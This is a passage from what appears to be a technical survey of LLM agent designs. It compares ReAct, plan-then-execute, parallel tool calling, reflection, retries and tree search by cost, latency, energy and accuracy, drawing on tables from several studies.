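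On average, the model accounted for 69.4% of the elapsed time and tools for 30.2%, but the split varied widely with the tool. A WebShop action took about 20 milliseconds because the shop ran on the same machine. A Wikipedia request took 1.2 seconds, and waiting for tools took up most of the run on HotpotQA. LLMCompiler overlapped planning with tool execution for only 18.2% of its time, yet it was more accurate and more efficient than ReAct on HotpotQA. It was less efficient than ReAct on WebShop, because each click depends on the page before it and planning ahead led to unnecessary calls.

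Loops also had less predictable running times than single calls. Most ordinary chat replies finished within 9.7 seconds, while a ReAct agent averaged 9.6 seconds on HotpotQA but had a much longer tail of slow runs. As the researchers raised the step limit, accuracy and average time levelled off, but the time of the slowest 5% of runs kept rising linearly. On a few tasks, the agent used every step it was allowed, with little benefit. Adding worked examples to the prompt at first improved accuracy and shortened the average run, because the agent needed fewer steps.

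Caching cut the time spent reading prompts by 60.1%, but the total time spent in the model by only 15.7%. It had a larger effect on server capacity, letting the server handle 5.6 times as many ReAct requests, compared with a 3% gain for ordinary chat. This helps explain why providers offer steep discounts on cached input.

Kim and colleagues measured the energy used by Reflexion and LATS, each at its most accurate settings on HotpotQA. The last column shows energy per question divided by the share of questions answered correctly.

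| Model and design | Accuracy (%) | Time per question (s) | Energy per question (Wh) | Energy per correct answer (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Reflexion | 38 | 649 | 41.5 | 109 |
| 8B, LATS | 80 | 381 | 22.8 | 28 |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67 | 720 | 348.4 | 520 |
| 70B, LATS | 82 | 306 | 158.5 | 193 |

A chat reply used 0.32 Wh on the small model and 2.55 Wh on the large one, so these agents used 62 to 137 times as much. Both figures were measured serving one request at a time, and a busy server handling many at once would use less energy for each. The most accurate settings are also the least efficient. Reflexion gained four points of accuracy when its time rose from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds, but gaining another four points from 56 seconds took 269.5 more seconds.

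With LATS, the large model used nearly seven times as much energy as the smaller one and scored two points higher. Each setting ran on only 50 questions, so that lead is a single question and isn't good evidence that the large model did better. Trying more branches at once was a better use of computation. When LATS went from one branch per step to 16, accuracy rose by 14.4 points and the average time fell by 196 seconds, though this required many more simultaneous model calls.

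### The same design in different scaffolds

Two programs that both implement ReAct can cost very different amounts to run. AgentRace's *Insights* describes tests of seven widely used agent frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds. Model calls took the largest share of the time in every scenario, and more than 85% in most frameworks even on the tool-heavy GAIA questions. That is a larger share than Kim and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models and tools.

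On the same GAIA questions, the average run used 1,381 tokens in the framework AutoGen and 101,772 in LlamaIndex, a 74-fold difference. The elapsed times were much closer, at 8.4 and 24.3 seconds. The frameworks differ in all three quantities in the formula. LlamaIndex returned very long observations, which raises s. CrewAI and AgentScope called a web tool 608 and 494 times, while no other framework called one more than 102 times, which raises n. Both also put their entire memory in each new prompt.

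AgentScope kept that memory after each question, so P kept growing. Over nine GAIA questions without a reset, its token count per question rose from about 1,430 to 8,720. When the agent started fresh each time, the ninth question used 941 tokens.

Unneeded tools also add to P, because the prompt must describe them. Giving the LangChain agent 20 irrelevant coding tools raised its usage from 7,753 to 13,283 tokens per question. In LlamaIndex the same change cut usage by two thirds, apparently because a longer list of tools made the agents less likely to call any of them. Across the frameworks, tool calls fell from 630 to 467. Using fewer tokens is not an improvement if the agent skipped a search it needed.

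### Runs that cost more and achieve less

The number of steps also varies between runs of the same agent on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to fix. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Input tokens made up most of the cost even with caching.

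Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then stopped improving. Models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files in the expensive runs, and about half of the less efficient models' file actions were repeats. Models tended to use more tokens on problems that experts expected to take longer, but the relationship was loose. When the researchers asked models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low.

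Cost may be easier to forecast once the run has begun, because the scaffold can measure how fast the context is growing. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts the remaining cost during the run from the number of calls and the growth of the input in each stretch, without asking a model for an estimate.

### Cost per correct answer

Cost per task favours designs that fail cheaply, whereas cost per correct answer charges the failures to the successes. If a design solves a share q of its tasks, and a solved task costs c₁ on average and a failed one c₀, then

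cost per correct answer = c₁ + c₀ × (1 − q)/q

Failed runs often cost more than successful ones. AgentRace found that they used slightly more tokens within most frameworks. In Bai and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, used about two million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. Some of the difference arose because the failed problems were harder, but the agents also seemed unable to recognise when to stop.

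Suppose the cached ReAct agent on GPT-5.4 mini solves 70% of its tasks in ten steps at $0.023 each, and fails the rest after reaching a 20-step limit, at $0.052 each. Its average cost per task is $0.031, but its cost per correct answer is $0.045, nearly twice the cost of a successful run. Stopping failing runs earlier would reduce the cost per correct answer, though successful runs would cost the same.

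At the worked prices, and if failures cost no more than successes, a ReAct agent has to be right 3.4 times as often as CoT with caching, or 9.7 times as often without it, to match CoT's cost per correct answer. It cannot do this on questions that CoT already answers correctly half the time. On tasks where CoT never succeeds, such as the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek's models could not solve without Python, any design that sometimes works costs less per correct answer.

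Cost per correct answer ignores the value of the tasks left unsolved. If CoT solves 60% of tasks and ReAct 80%, CoT's correct answers cost 1.1 cents each and ReAct's 2.8 cents. But the additional correct answers from ReAct cost about 8 cents each, and a user who values an answer at 50 cents should pay for them. Cost per correct answer also leaves out the work of checking. If a person spends 50 cents' worth of time reviewing every answer, ReAct becomes cheaper, at a total of 65 cents per correct answer compared with 84 cents for CoT.

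Dividing cost by the success rate also gives the expected cost of repeating a task until it succeeds, but only if someone can recognise a correct answer and each attempt has the same chance of success. Neither condition is safe to assume. One fifth of Bai and colleagues' problems were not solved by any of the eight models, and paying for more attempts at those would probably have helped very little.

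Another fair comparison gives each design the same budget and counts successes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 financial questions, counting each input token as 0.17 of an output token to match the prices. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call, while the other planned its searches, drafted answers and ran each draft through an automatic checker. With 1,000 output-equivalent tokens, worth less than half a cent, the single call answered 18% of the questions and the planning system 0.1%, because the plan used up its budget. With 1,500 tokens, the planning system led by 24% to 20.6%, and it stayed three to five points ahead at every larger budget, up to 42,000 tokens.

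## What is gained and lost by planning every step first?

In the worked cost example, plan-then-execute was the cheapest way to make nine tool calls because the model read the results once instead of rereading them at every step. This saving requires the model to choose all nine calls before seeing any results.

### What ReWOO saved

Xu and colleagues built ReWOO in 2023 to test how well a model could plan without seeing results. Its planner chooses every tool call before any of them run, its workers run the calls, and its solver reads the results once and answers. Prompting the solver to use the evidence with caution improved accuracy in the tests, probably because the solver could then make up for some bad plans and results.

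The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on six sets of questions. The "no tools" column shows the better of direct answering and CoT.

| Question set | No tools, accuracy (%) | ReAct, accuracy (%) | ReWOO, accuracy (%) | ReAct, tokens | ReWOO, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
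| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics questions | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports questions | 68.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

Xu and colleagues report that ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 points more accurate. The 64% is the saving in total tokens across all six datasets. Savings on individual datasets ranged from 24% to 80% and averaged 51%, and the accuracy gains in the table average only 2.6 points. HotpotQA dominates the total because its prompt held six worked examples. The ReAct versions of these examples included long search results, and the agent reread the examples about five times per question. Prompt caching, which providers introduced later, would remove much of the cost of this rereading.

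On three of the six sets, a single call without tools beat both designs, so whether to use tools mattered more there than the order of planning and acting.

To see why ReWOO was slightly more accurate, the researchers labelled 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each design, sometimes giving a run more than one label. The reasoning went wrong in 76 of the ReAct failures and 51 of the ReWOO failures. ReAct ran out of context in 18 and ReWOO in none. But ReWOO more often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence (11 failures against 3 for ReAct) and more often got nothing useful from a search (29 against 20).

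The ReWOO paper also reports a test in which every tool replied "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. The ReAct agents tended to alternate between failing tools until they ran out of context, whereas a ReWOO plan ends after a fixed number of steps and the solver still answers. This is weak evidence for planning, since the same model scored 37.8% by answering directly without tools. A step limit followed by a chain-of-thought answer, like the fallback rule in the original ReAct experiments, should protect a ReAct agent from tool failure at least as well.

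Xu and colleagues also identified a kind of task that ReWOO can't handle efficiently. In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to put a vase in a safe, but the vase could be in any of about two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets. Because the planner can't look before it plans, it has to include a step for each location, so every run is as long as the worst-case search.

### Running independent calls together

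ReWOO mainly reduces token use. LLMCompiler, introduced in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), also saves time. Its planner writes a dependency graph, which lists the tool calls and the earlier results each one needs. For the question of how much Microsoft's market value must rise to pass Apple's, the graph contains two searches and a calculation that uses both results. The scaffold starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, so the two searches run together. It can start the first search while the planner is still writing the rest of the graph. When all the calls have finished, the model either answers or writes a new graph.

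The researchers compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with an OpenAI feature, released at about the same time, that lets a model request several tool calls in one response. The HotpotQA test used only questions that compare two things. The film task needs eight independent lookups, and ParallelQA mixes searches with calculations that depend on them. The HotpotQA and film tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ParallelQA used GPT-4 Turbo.

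| Task | Design | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 62.5 | 7.1 | $5.00 |
| HotpotQA | Loop with parallel calls | 62.1 | 4.4 | $2.66 |
| HotpotQA | LLMCompiler | 62.0 | 4.0 | $1.47 |
| Film recommendation | ReAct | 72.5 | 20.5 | $20.46 |
| Film recommendation | Loop with parallel calls | 77.0 | 7.4 | $6.14 |
| Film recommendation | LLMCompiler | 77.1 | 5.5 | $3.04 |
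| ParallelQA | ReAct | 89.1 | 35.9 | $480 |
| ParallelQA | Loop with parallel calls | 87.3 | 19.3 | $260 |
| ParallelQA | LLMCompiler | 89.4 | 16.7 | $103 |

On each task, the loop with parallel calls achieved 85% to 87% of LLMCompiler's time saving. Most of the speedup therefore came from running independent calls together, which doesn't require a complete plan. LLMCompiler's full graph kept a larger advantage in cost, especially on ParallelQA, where the loop needs a new model call for each layer of dependent steps while the graph covers all the layers at once.

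With GPT-4, LLMCompiler also did well on WebShop, succeeding on 55.6% of the instructions, compared with 35.2% for ReAct, but it took 26.7 seconds instead of 19.9. LLMCompiler had a tool that opens every product in the search results and collects its details, while ReAct agents tended to buy after seeing too few products. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the graph from that of the tool. The tool may also explain why the KAIST timing study found LLMCompiler less efficient than ReAct on the same shop.

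### When the graph becomes faster

A plan takes time to write, so it slows down easy tasks. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, looked for the point at which planning saves more time than it takes. They ran 40 queries once each with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. The hardest needed current astronomical data and several calculations. Their ReAct agent could also make several tool calls at once.

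KAIJU's graph design has three versions, which differ in how often a model reviews the results and can change the graph. The model does this between waves of dependent calls in Reflect, after a set number of results in nReflect, and after every result in Orchestrator.

| Mean time (s) | ReAct | nReflect | Reflect | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Targeted | 11.3 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
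| Complex | 28.9 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 33.5 |
| Computational | 43.7 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

The point at which planning ahead becomes faster than ReAct depends on the version. nReflect was faster from the targeted queries upward and Reflect was faster from the complex queries upward, while Orchestrator was always slower. With ten queries per level, a threefold gap is worth taking seriously, but the 0.3-second gap between ReAct and nReflect on simple queries is not.

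The designs differed in their models as well as in the order of their steps. The graph versions used GPT-4.1 only to plan and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to review results, while ReAct used GPT-4.1 throughout. Guerin and Guerin count this as an advantage of the graph design, because it's hard to switch to a cheaper model for part of a loop's conversation, but the smaller model accounts for some of the graph versions' speed.

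ReAct failed two of the ten computational queries after its context filled up, while the graph versions completed all ten. On some other queries, ReAct was faster because it did less. When asked for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun, it hit a search limit on its first try and answered after 3.6 seconds from what the model had learned in training. The graph design ran both of its planned searches and took 6.1 seconds.

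### How errors add up

A fixed plan fails if any step it depends on fails. If each of n steps works with probability p and failures aren't repaired, the plan works with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, a ten-step plan works about 60% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same calculation to steps that are 99% reliable, and the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps.

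Now suppose that an agent notices a failed step with probability d and retries it once, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then works with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, the agent completes a ten-step task 77% of the time when it notices half of its failures, 89% when it notices four fifths, and 98% when it notices them all. Even when it notices every failure, it averages only half a retry per run. Retrying therefore adds little work, and most of the benefit depends on noticing failures.

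Agents are often poor at noticing their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a set of 2,518 trajectories in which they rarely caught their mistakes and often failed to recover from the first one. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail mainly because the agent can't see its first error, and that an outside signal could show where it happened. The paper treats its evidence on self-detection as preliminary because the samples were small. A loop gives the agent a chance to correct itself at every step, but in practice the agent may be unlikely to notice its errors.

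The formula pⁿ is also only a rough guide, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent never fails a step on 90% of tasks and fails half its steps on the other 10%. Its steps succeed 95% of the time on average, but it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, not the 60% that the formula gives. Dependence can also lower success if one error makes the next more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got longer, and concluded that it is wrong to model errors as independent.

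### A plan that never changes

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) tests planning on an old robotics puzzle in which a monkey has to move and climb boxes to reach a banana. Each agent ran 100 times in each of 15 scenes. In the classic scenes, the agent can see everything and its actions have predictable results. In the "comprehensive" scenes, the sizes of distant boxes are hidden, and the monkey may crush a box by climbing on it.

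Their static planner reproduced MLDT, an earlier system. It writes a plan at the start, keeps it in the prompt, and chooses actions one at a time without revising the plan. The last column shows an agent that can request a new plan at any point.

| Success (%) | Act-only | Static plan | ReAct | Plan with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, easy | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Classic, medium | 86 | 85 | 87 | 85 |
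| Classic, hard | 0 | 0 | 53 | 66 |
| Comprehensive, easy | 97 | 98 | 99 | 94 |
| Comprehensive, medium | 3 | 12 | 68 | 89 |
| Comprehensive, hard | 0 | 0 | 18 | 32 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that a static plan can't cope when the environment breaks its assumptions. The medium scenes support this, since hidden sizes and crushed boxes cut the static planner's success from 85% to 12% but ReAct's only from 87% to 68%. But the static planner also scored zero on the hard classic scene, where none of its assumptions failed, and 98% on the easy comprehensive one, where its assumptions did fail. The act-only agent, which had no plan, scored almost the same as the static planner throughout. Neither agent reasoned in writing between actions, and the lack of written reasoning may explain the failures just as well as the fixed plan does.

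The static planner used few steps and tokens when it failed. On the hardest scene, it stopped after an average of 23 of the 300 permitted steps and used about 236,000 tokens, against 7.4 million for ReAct. Stopping early is an advantage if failure is harmless and someone can start the task over. In a medium scene with crushable boxes, the static planner succeeded in 40% of trials and ReAct in 57%, but the expected time to a first success was 113 seconds for the planner and 1,371 for ReAct.

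The agent that could revise its plan also kept notes and reasoned only when it chose to. Jia and colleagues isolated the effect of the planning tool by testing the same agent without it. The tool raised success by 8 to 28 points in the five hardest scenes. On the easiest scene, where every agent succeeded in at least 97% of trials, the planning agent used nearly three times as many tokens as the act-only agent.

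### Revising the plan, and what it costs

Designs differ in what triggers a revision. LLMCompiler waits until the whole graph has finished before revising its plan. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that plans again when progress stalls or a step becomes impossible. Replanning can help simply because the agent has seen more by then. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals after one round of replanning, although their new plans resembled human plans less than the old ones.

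Each revision of the plan needs another model call that reads the results so far. In the worked example, with caching, the plan-then-execute run cost 1.2 cents and the ReAct run 2.3 cents. A revision as long as the original 600-token plan takes about 6.5 seconds to write and adds just under 0.4 cents, so three revisions use up the whole saving. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that for robots these calls become slower and less predictable as the history grows. Its controller therefore decides at each possible revision whether to call the planner, and limits the tokens and time the call may use.

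The agent can also plan a few steps at a time. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the model writes up to five actions in one call and predicts the result of each, such as a cup moving into the oven. The scaffold compares each prediction with what happens. If they match, it runs the next action without calling the model. If they don't, for example because the oven is closed, it discards the remaining actions and the model plans again. Actions such as looking around have no predictable result, so the scaffold runs them without a check and then discards any later actions written without the new information.

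On ALFWorld, this method averaged 88.6 across three models, against 88.8 for ReAct, with 35% lower token costs. On a science simulation and a household task with images, it again scored within a point of ReAct, with token costs 31% and 29% lower. Running batches without checks was even cheaper but scored 5 to 10 points below ReAct. Replanning only when the environment reported an error was also cheaper, but in two tests it scored 3.7 and 5.2 points lower than checking every prediction.

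The share of correct predictions suggests how far ahead it is worth planning. About 67% of the checked predictions matched in the text environments and 29% in the one with images. If each action had that chance of matching, a batch of five would run for an average of about 2.6 actions in text and 1.4 with images. Zhu and colleagues note that a match shows only that an action did what the model expected, not that it was the right action.

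### Checking a plan before it runs

Checking a plan before the first tool call could catch a bad one before it leads to a failed run. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 164 simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. All the designs acted through a ReAct loop. In one, the agent first wrote a plan to guide the loop. In another, a second model call first checked the plan for missing information, wrong tool inputs and unmet conditions, and sent it back for revision if it failed the check.

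| Model | Design | Success (%) | Tokens per task | Model time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ReAct | 43 | 86,000 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan, unchecked | 51 | 95,000 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan, checked | 46 | 98,000 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 46 | 142,000 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | Plan, unchecked | 49 | 161,000 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | Plan, checked | 45 | 180,000 | 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | ReAct | 18 | 374,000 | 61 |
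| Llama 4 Maverick | Plan, unchecked | 18 | 412,000 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plan, checked | 14 | 399,000 | 66 |

Each design ran once per task, and chance alone could move the GPT scores by about eight points either way, so the table doesn't show which design is best. There is no sign in it that checking helped. Compared with the unchecked plan, checking used 3% more tokens and took 22% more time on GPT-5.4, and used 12% more tokens and took 7% more time on GPT-4.1. On Llama, it used slightly fewer tokens and took slightly less time.

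Rezaeian and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same starting plans with and without a check. Up to five rounds of checking by GPT-5.4 added 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task but didn't change success. When they told the agent that its plan had been accepted without checking it, success fell by 7.3 points, possibly because the agent kept following a plan that the conversation had made outdated.

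Planning did much better than ReAct on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool calls. With GPT-5.4, ReAct solved 61% and both planning designs solved 94%. Only 47% of runs with the unchecked plan had no invalid calls, compared with 69% for ReAct and 94% for the checked plan. Most of the runs with an invalid call still succeeded because the agent corrected itself. For instance, an agent might try to delete a contact using a phone number instead of the contact's identifier, get an error, look up the identifier and try again. The check would be worthwhile if an invalid call could trigger an alarm or need a person to sort it out.

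Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that BFCL mostly tests sequences of calls that a model can work out in advance, whereas customers reveal new information as they talk, which can make a plan out of date. They did not test this explanation. How closely an agent follows its plan may also matter. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) notes that an ordinary ReAct loop can depart from a plan in its prompt.

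### Which tasks suit a plan

Planning first suits tasks whose tool calls can be listed in advance, with every input coming from the request or a named earlier result. One example is looking up the same figure for eight companies. Planning first saves the most time when the lookups are independent, and the most money when a long chain of calls would otherwise make the model reread its history.

A loop suits tasks where the next step depends on something not yet known, such as which drawer holds the vase, whether a box will collapse or what the customer will ask for next. It also suits very short tasks, because planning one or two calls takes more time than it saves.

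Many tasks mix steps that can be planned in advance with steps that depend on earlier results. An airline agent handling a cancellation could fetch the booking, the fare rules and the customer's status together, since it will need all three whatever the customer says. It would then have to choose its next steps one at a time, because the choice between a refund, a credit and a new flight depends on the fare rules and the customer's reply.

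## When do checking, retrying and searching repay their cost?

A plan or a loop gives an agent one attempt at a task. If one attempt isn't reliable enough, a developer can use more computation in several ways. With reflection, the model criticises its attempt and tries again. A scaffold can also run the same agent several times from the beginning and have a judge, usually another model call, choose one result. In a search, the model proposes several next steps or plans, scores them and continues with the most promising.

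These methods help only if something can tell good attempts from bad ones. Suppose that at least one of several attempts is right with probability A, and that when a right one exists, the judge picks a right one with probability s. The final answer is then right with probability

A × s

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, choosing one at random also succeeds with probability p. A judge improves on random choice only when s, its probability of choosing a successful attempt when one exists, is greater than p/A, where A is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. For example, if a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time and at least one of three succeeds 60% of the time, the judge has to choose correctly in more than two thirds of the cases where a success exists.

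### Checks from outside the model

In programming, running the code against tests can supply the signal. Shinn and colleagues measured what tests contribute to *Reflexion* by removing parts of it and running GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems.

| Design | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 |
| Reflection without tests | 52 |
| Tests without reflection | 60 |
| Tests and reflection | 68 |

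Without tests, the agent couldn't detect when a program already worked, so it kept editing and sometimes broke the program. But each eight-point gap is only four problems, so any one gap could be due to chance.

In *Reflexion*, the model wrote its own tests, so running the code was an outside check but the expected outputs were the model's own. *Reflexion* raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the self-written tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. An agent that stops at the first program that passes such tests can't score much above 84% on MBPP, and GPT-4 was already at 80%. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct.

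The environment can also provide the signal. In ALFWorld, the game reports when a task is complete, and Shinn and colleagues added a rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With GPT-3 and up to 12 retries, *Reflexion* solved 130 of the 134 games. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw the lamp on the first desk but tried to use it at the second and failed. It then wrote a note of the lamp's location and solved the game in a few actions on the next attempt. On WebShop, the notes didn't help, and the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving.

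A judge can also look for evidence beyond the agent's own account. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a judge tools to inspect the files an agent had produced and the state of its environment. Their system, which also revises its own procedures during the task, scored 2.3 to 4.1 points above the best competing methods on three benchmarks. The improved judge also identified successful results in a fixed set of attempts, so some of the gain required no new attempts.

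### Self-criticism

Self-criticism takes fewer resources than outside feedback, but the evidence that it helps is much weaker. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* compares the two across arithmetic, common-sense, planning and coding tasks. Outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison, while self-correction gave mixed and often negative results. In one code-repair test, GPT-4 succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people.

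*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to blind spots that the critic shares with the writer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are better at fixing a mistake someone has pointed out than at noticing one. A model may judge its own work poorly even with outside evidence. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a model that evaluated its own output did worse than an independent observer, although both could use a program that recomputed the results.

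Some models benefit more from self-criticism than others. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a method in which the model checks its reasoning, identifies the faulty step and corrects it without outside help. Accuracy rose by 8 to 22 points on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but changed by only −2 to +4 points on six Llama and Qwen models. Self-criticism can therefore help, but developers should test it on their own model before adopting it.

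Showing an agent its own failure can also make it more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to write a failed tool call again once the call and its error message were in their context. With greedy decoding, they wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's text, which the models tended to copy. A fresh attempt with a short note may avoid this problem. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Shinn and colleagues found that a written reflection added eight points beyond what the agent gained from seeing the record of its last attempt.

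### Searching over partial solutions

An agent that searches can abandon a bad start early, whereas one that reflects or retries judges its work after finishing it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested search on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

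The scaffold treats each equation as a step. The model proposes several equations, then rates the chance of reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as sure, maybe or impossible. The scaffold collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the five best candidates and repeats until it has three equations.

GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games with chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), 9% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Tree of Thoughts still solved 45% when it kept only one candidate per step. A perfect judge picking the best of 100 CoT attempts at each game would have reached 49%. About 60% of CoT attempts had already failed after the first equation, and CoT cannot go back to fix a mistake.

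*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search took roughly 280 model calls per game, with about 70 partial solutions visited at four calls each. A short program could solve every game by trying all combinations, so the result matters mainly for problems with no such program. The gain was small on easier questions. Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. In the planning test with hidden rules, it was not the best strategy for any model.

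Search also depends on how well the model rates possible steps. On small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct but rare word as impossible, which made Tree of Thoughts drop a good branch. Tree of Thoughts solved 4 of 20 puzzles, but it would have solved 7 if it had always output the best grid it reached. Removing the pruning made the results worse overall, although the search then found three solutions that it had missed with pruning.

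LATS, which the KAIST timing study tested, extends tree search to agents with tools. Its branches contain actions and the resulting observations, and the outcome of a branch changes the scores of the steps that led to it. Before trying another branch, the scaffold has to return the environment to an earlier state, which is easy after a Wikipedia search or in a simulated house but may be impossible after a payment or a sent email.

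### Why three tries are worth less than they seem

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) separates the value of search from the value of extra attempts. In its search design, the model writes up to four competing plans, such as one to look for a tomato in the fridge and another to look on the countertop. The scaffold runs each plan from a fresh start. A judge then compares summaries of the runs with a list of requirements drawn from the task, without knowing which runs succeeded.

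Because search averaged about three plans per task, the researchers also ran plain ReAct three times and gave the results to the same judge. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of website tasks, WebArena and Mind2Web. The "if independent" column shows how often at least one of three ReAct runs would succeed if every run had the same chance of success on every task, independent of the other runs.

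| Success (%) | One ReAct run | Any of three, if independent | Any of three, measured | Judge's choice of three | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 82 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 84 | 59.4 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 77 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 16 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

If runs on ALFWorld were independent, at least one of three would succeed in 1 − 0.56³ = 82% of games. The measured figure was 60% because the agent tended to fail the same games each time. These results fit a simple model in which the agent never solves 39% of the games and solves each of the others 72% of the time. Under that model, retries could not raise success above 61%. Shinn and colleagues saw a more extreme case on HotpotQA, where plain agents never solved a question on a later try after failing the first, even with random token sampling.

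The judge captured about half of the difference between one run and the best of three on ALFWorld, but did no better than a random choice on WebArena.

These losses reduce the value of a retry. Suppose each run costs 2.3 cents, as the cached ReAct run does in the worked bill. On ALFWorld, two extra runs cost 4.6 cents and raise the success rate by 8.6 points with this judge, so they pay off only if a solved task is worth more than about 53 cents, not counting the cost of the judge. With a reliable outside check, the scaffold could stop at the first success. Under the simple model above, it would then need about one extra run on average and gain 16 points, which would lower the threshold to about 14 cents.

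On ALFWorld, search did far better than even the best possible choice among the three ReAct runs, so its individual runs must have been better. This may be partly because different plans send the agent to different places, while repeated ReAct runs tend to make the same mistakes. The scaffold also made the agent follow its plans. A ReAct agent that only had a plan in its prompt solved 48.0% of the games, and just 27% of its runs carried out the planned steps in order. (The 27% is imprecise, because two people who judged 100 such runs agreed on only 71.) A hierarchical design, which divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers, solved 84.0% in one attempt. Most of the gain over ReAct therefore did not require several competing plans, although the hierarchical design used more tokens than search.

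Search did not improve results on Mind2Web. The researchers point out that an agent there must choose the right page element and the right operation at every step, so mistakes in carrying out a plan can matter more than the plan's quality. On SWE-bench Verified, three ReAct runs with the judge scored slightly higher than search. The model also matters. Search with Google's Gemma-4-26B solved 49.5% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 60.0% for the hierarchical design.

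### What the extra tokens buy

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares ways of improving a ReAct agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using three random seeds. Two of the benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER, require searching, while GSM8K mostly requires reasoning with a calculator. The "one revision" design adds a model call that reviews the finished run and may rewrite the answer without using tools. The "combined" design runs the agent three times and has the model write a final answer from all three records.

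| Accuracy (%) and tokens per task | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3 (9,200) | 62.2 (3,500) | 75.7 (3,700) |
| One revision | 39.2 (12,400) | 63.7 (6,000) | 85.9 (4,800) |
| Vote of three runs | 44.4 (27,800) | 63.3 (10,800) | 79.2 (11,400) |
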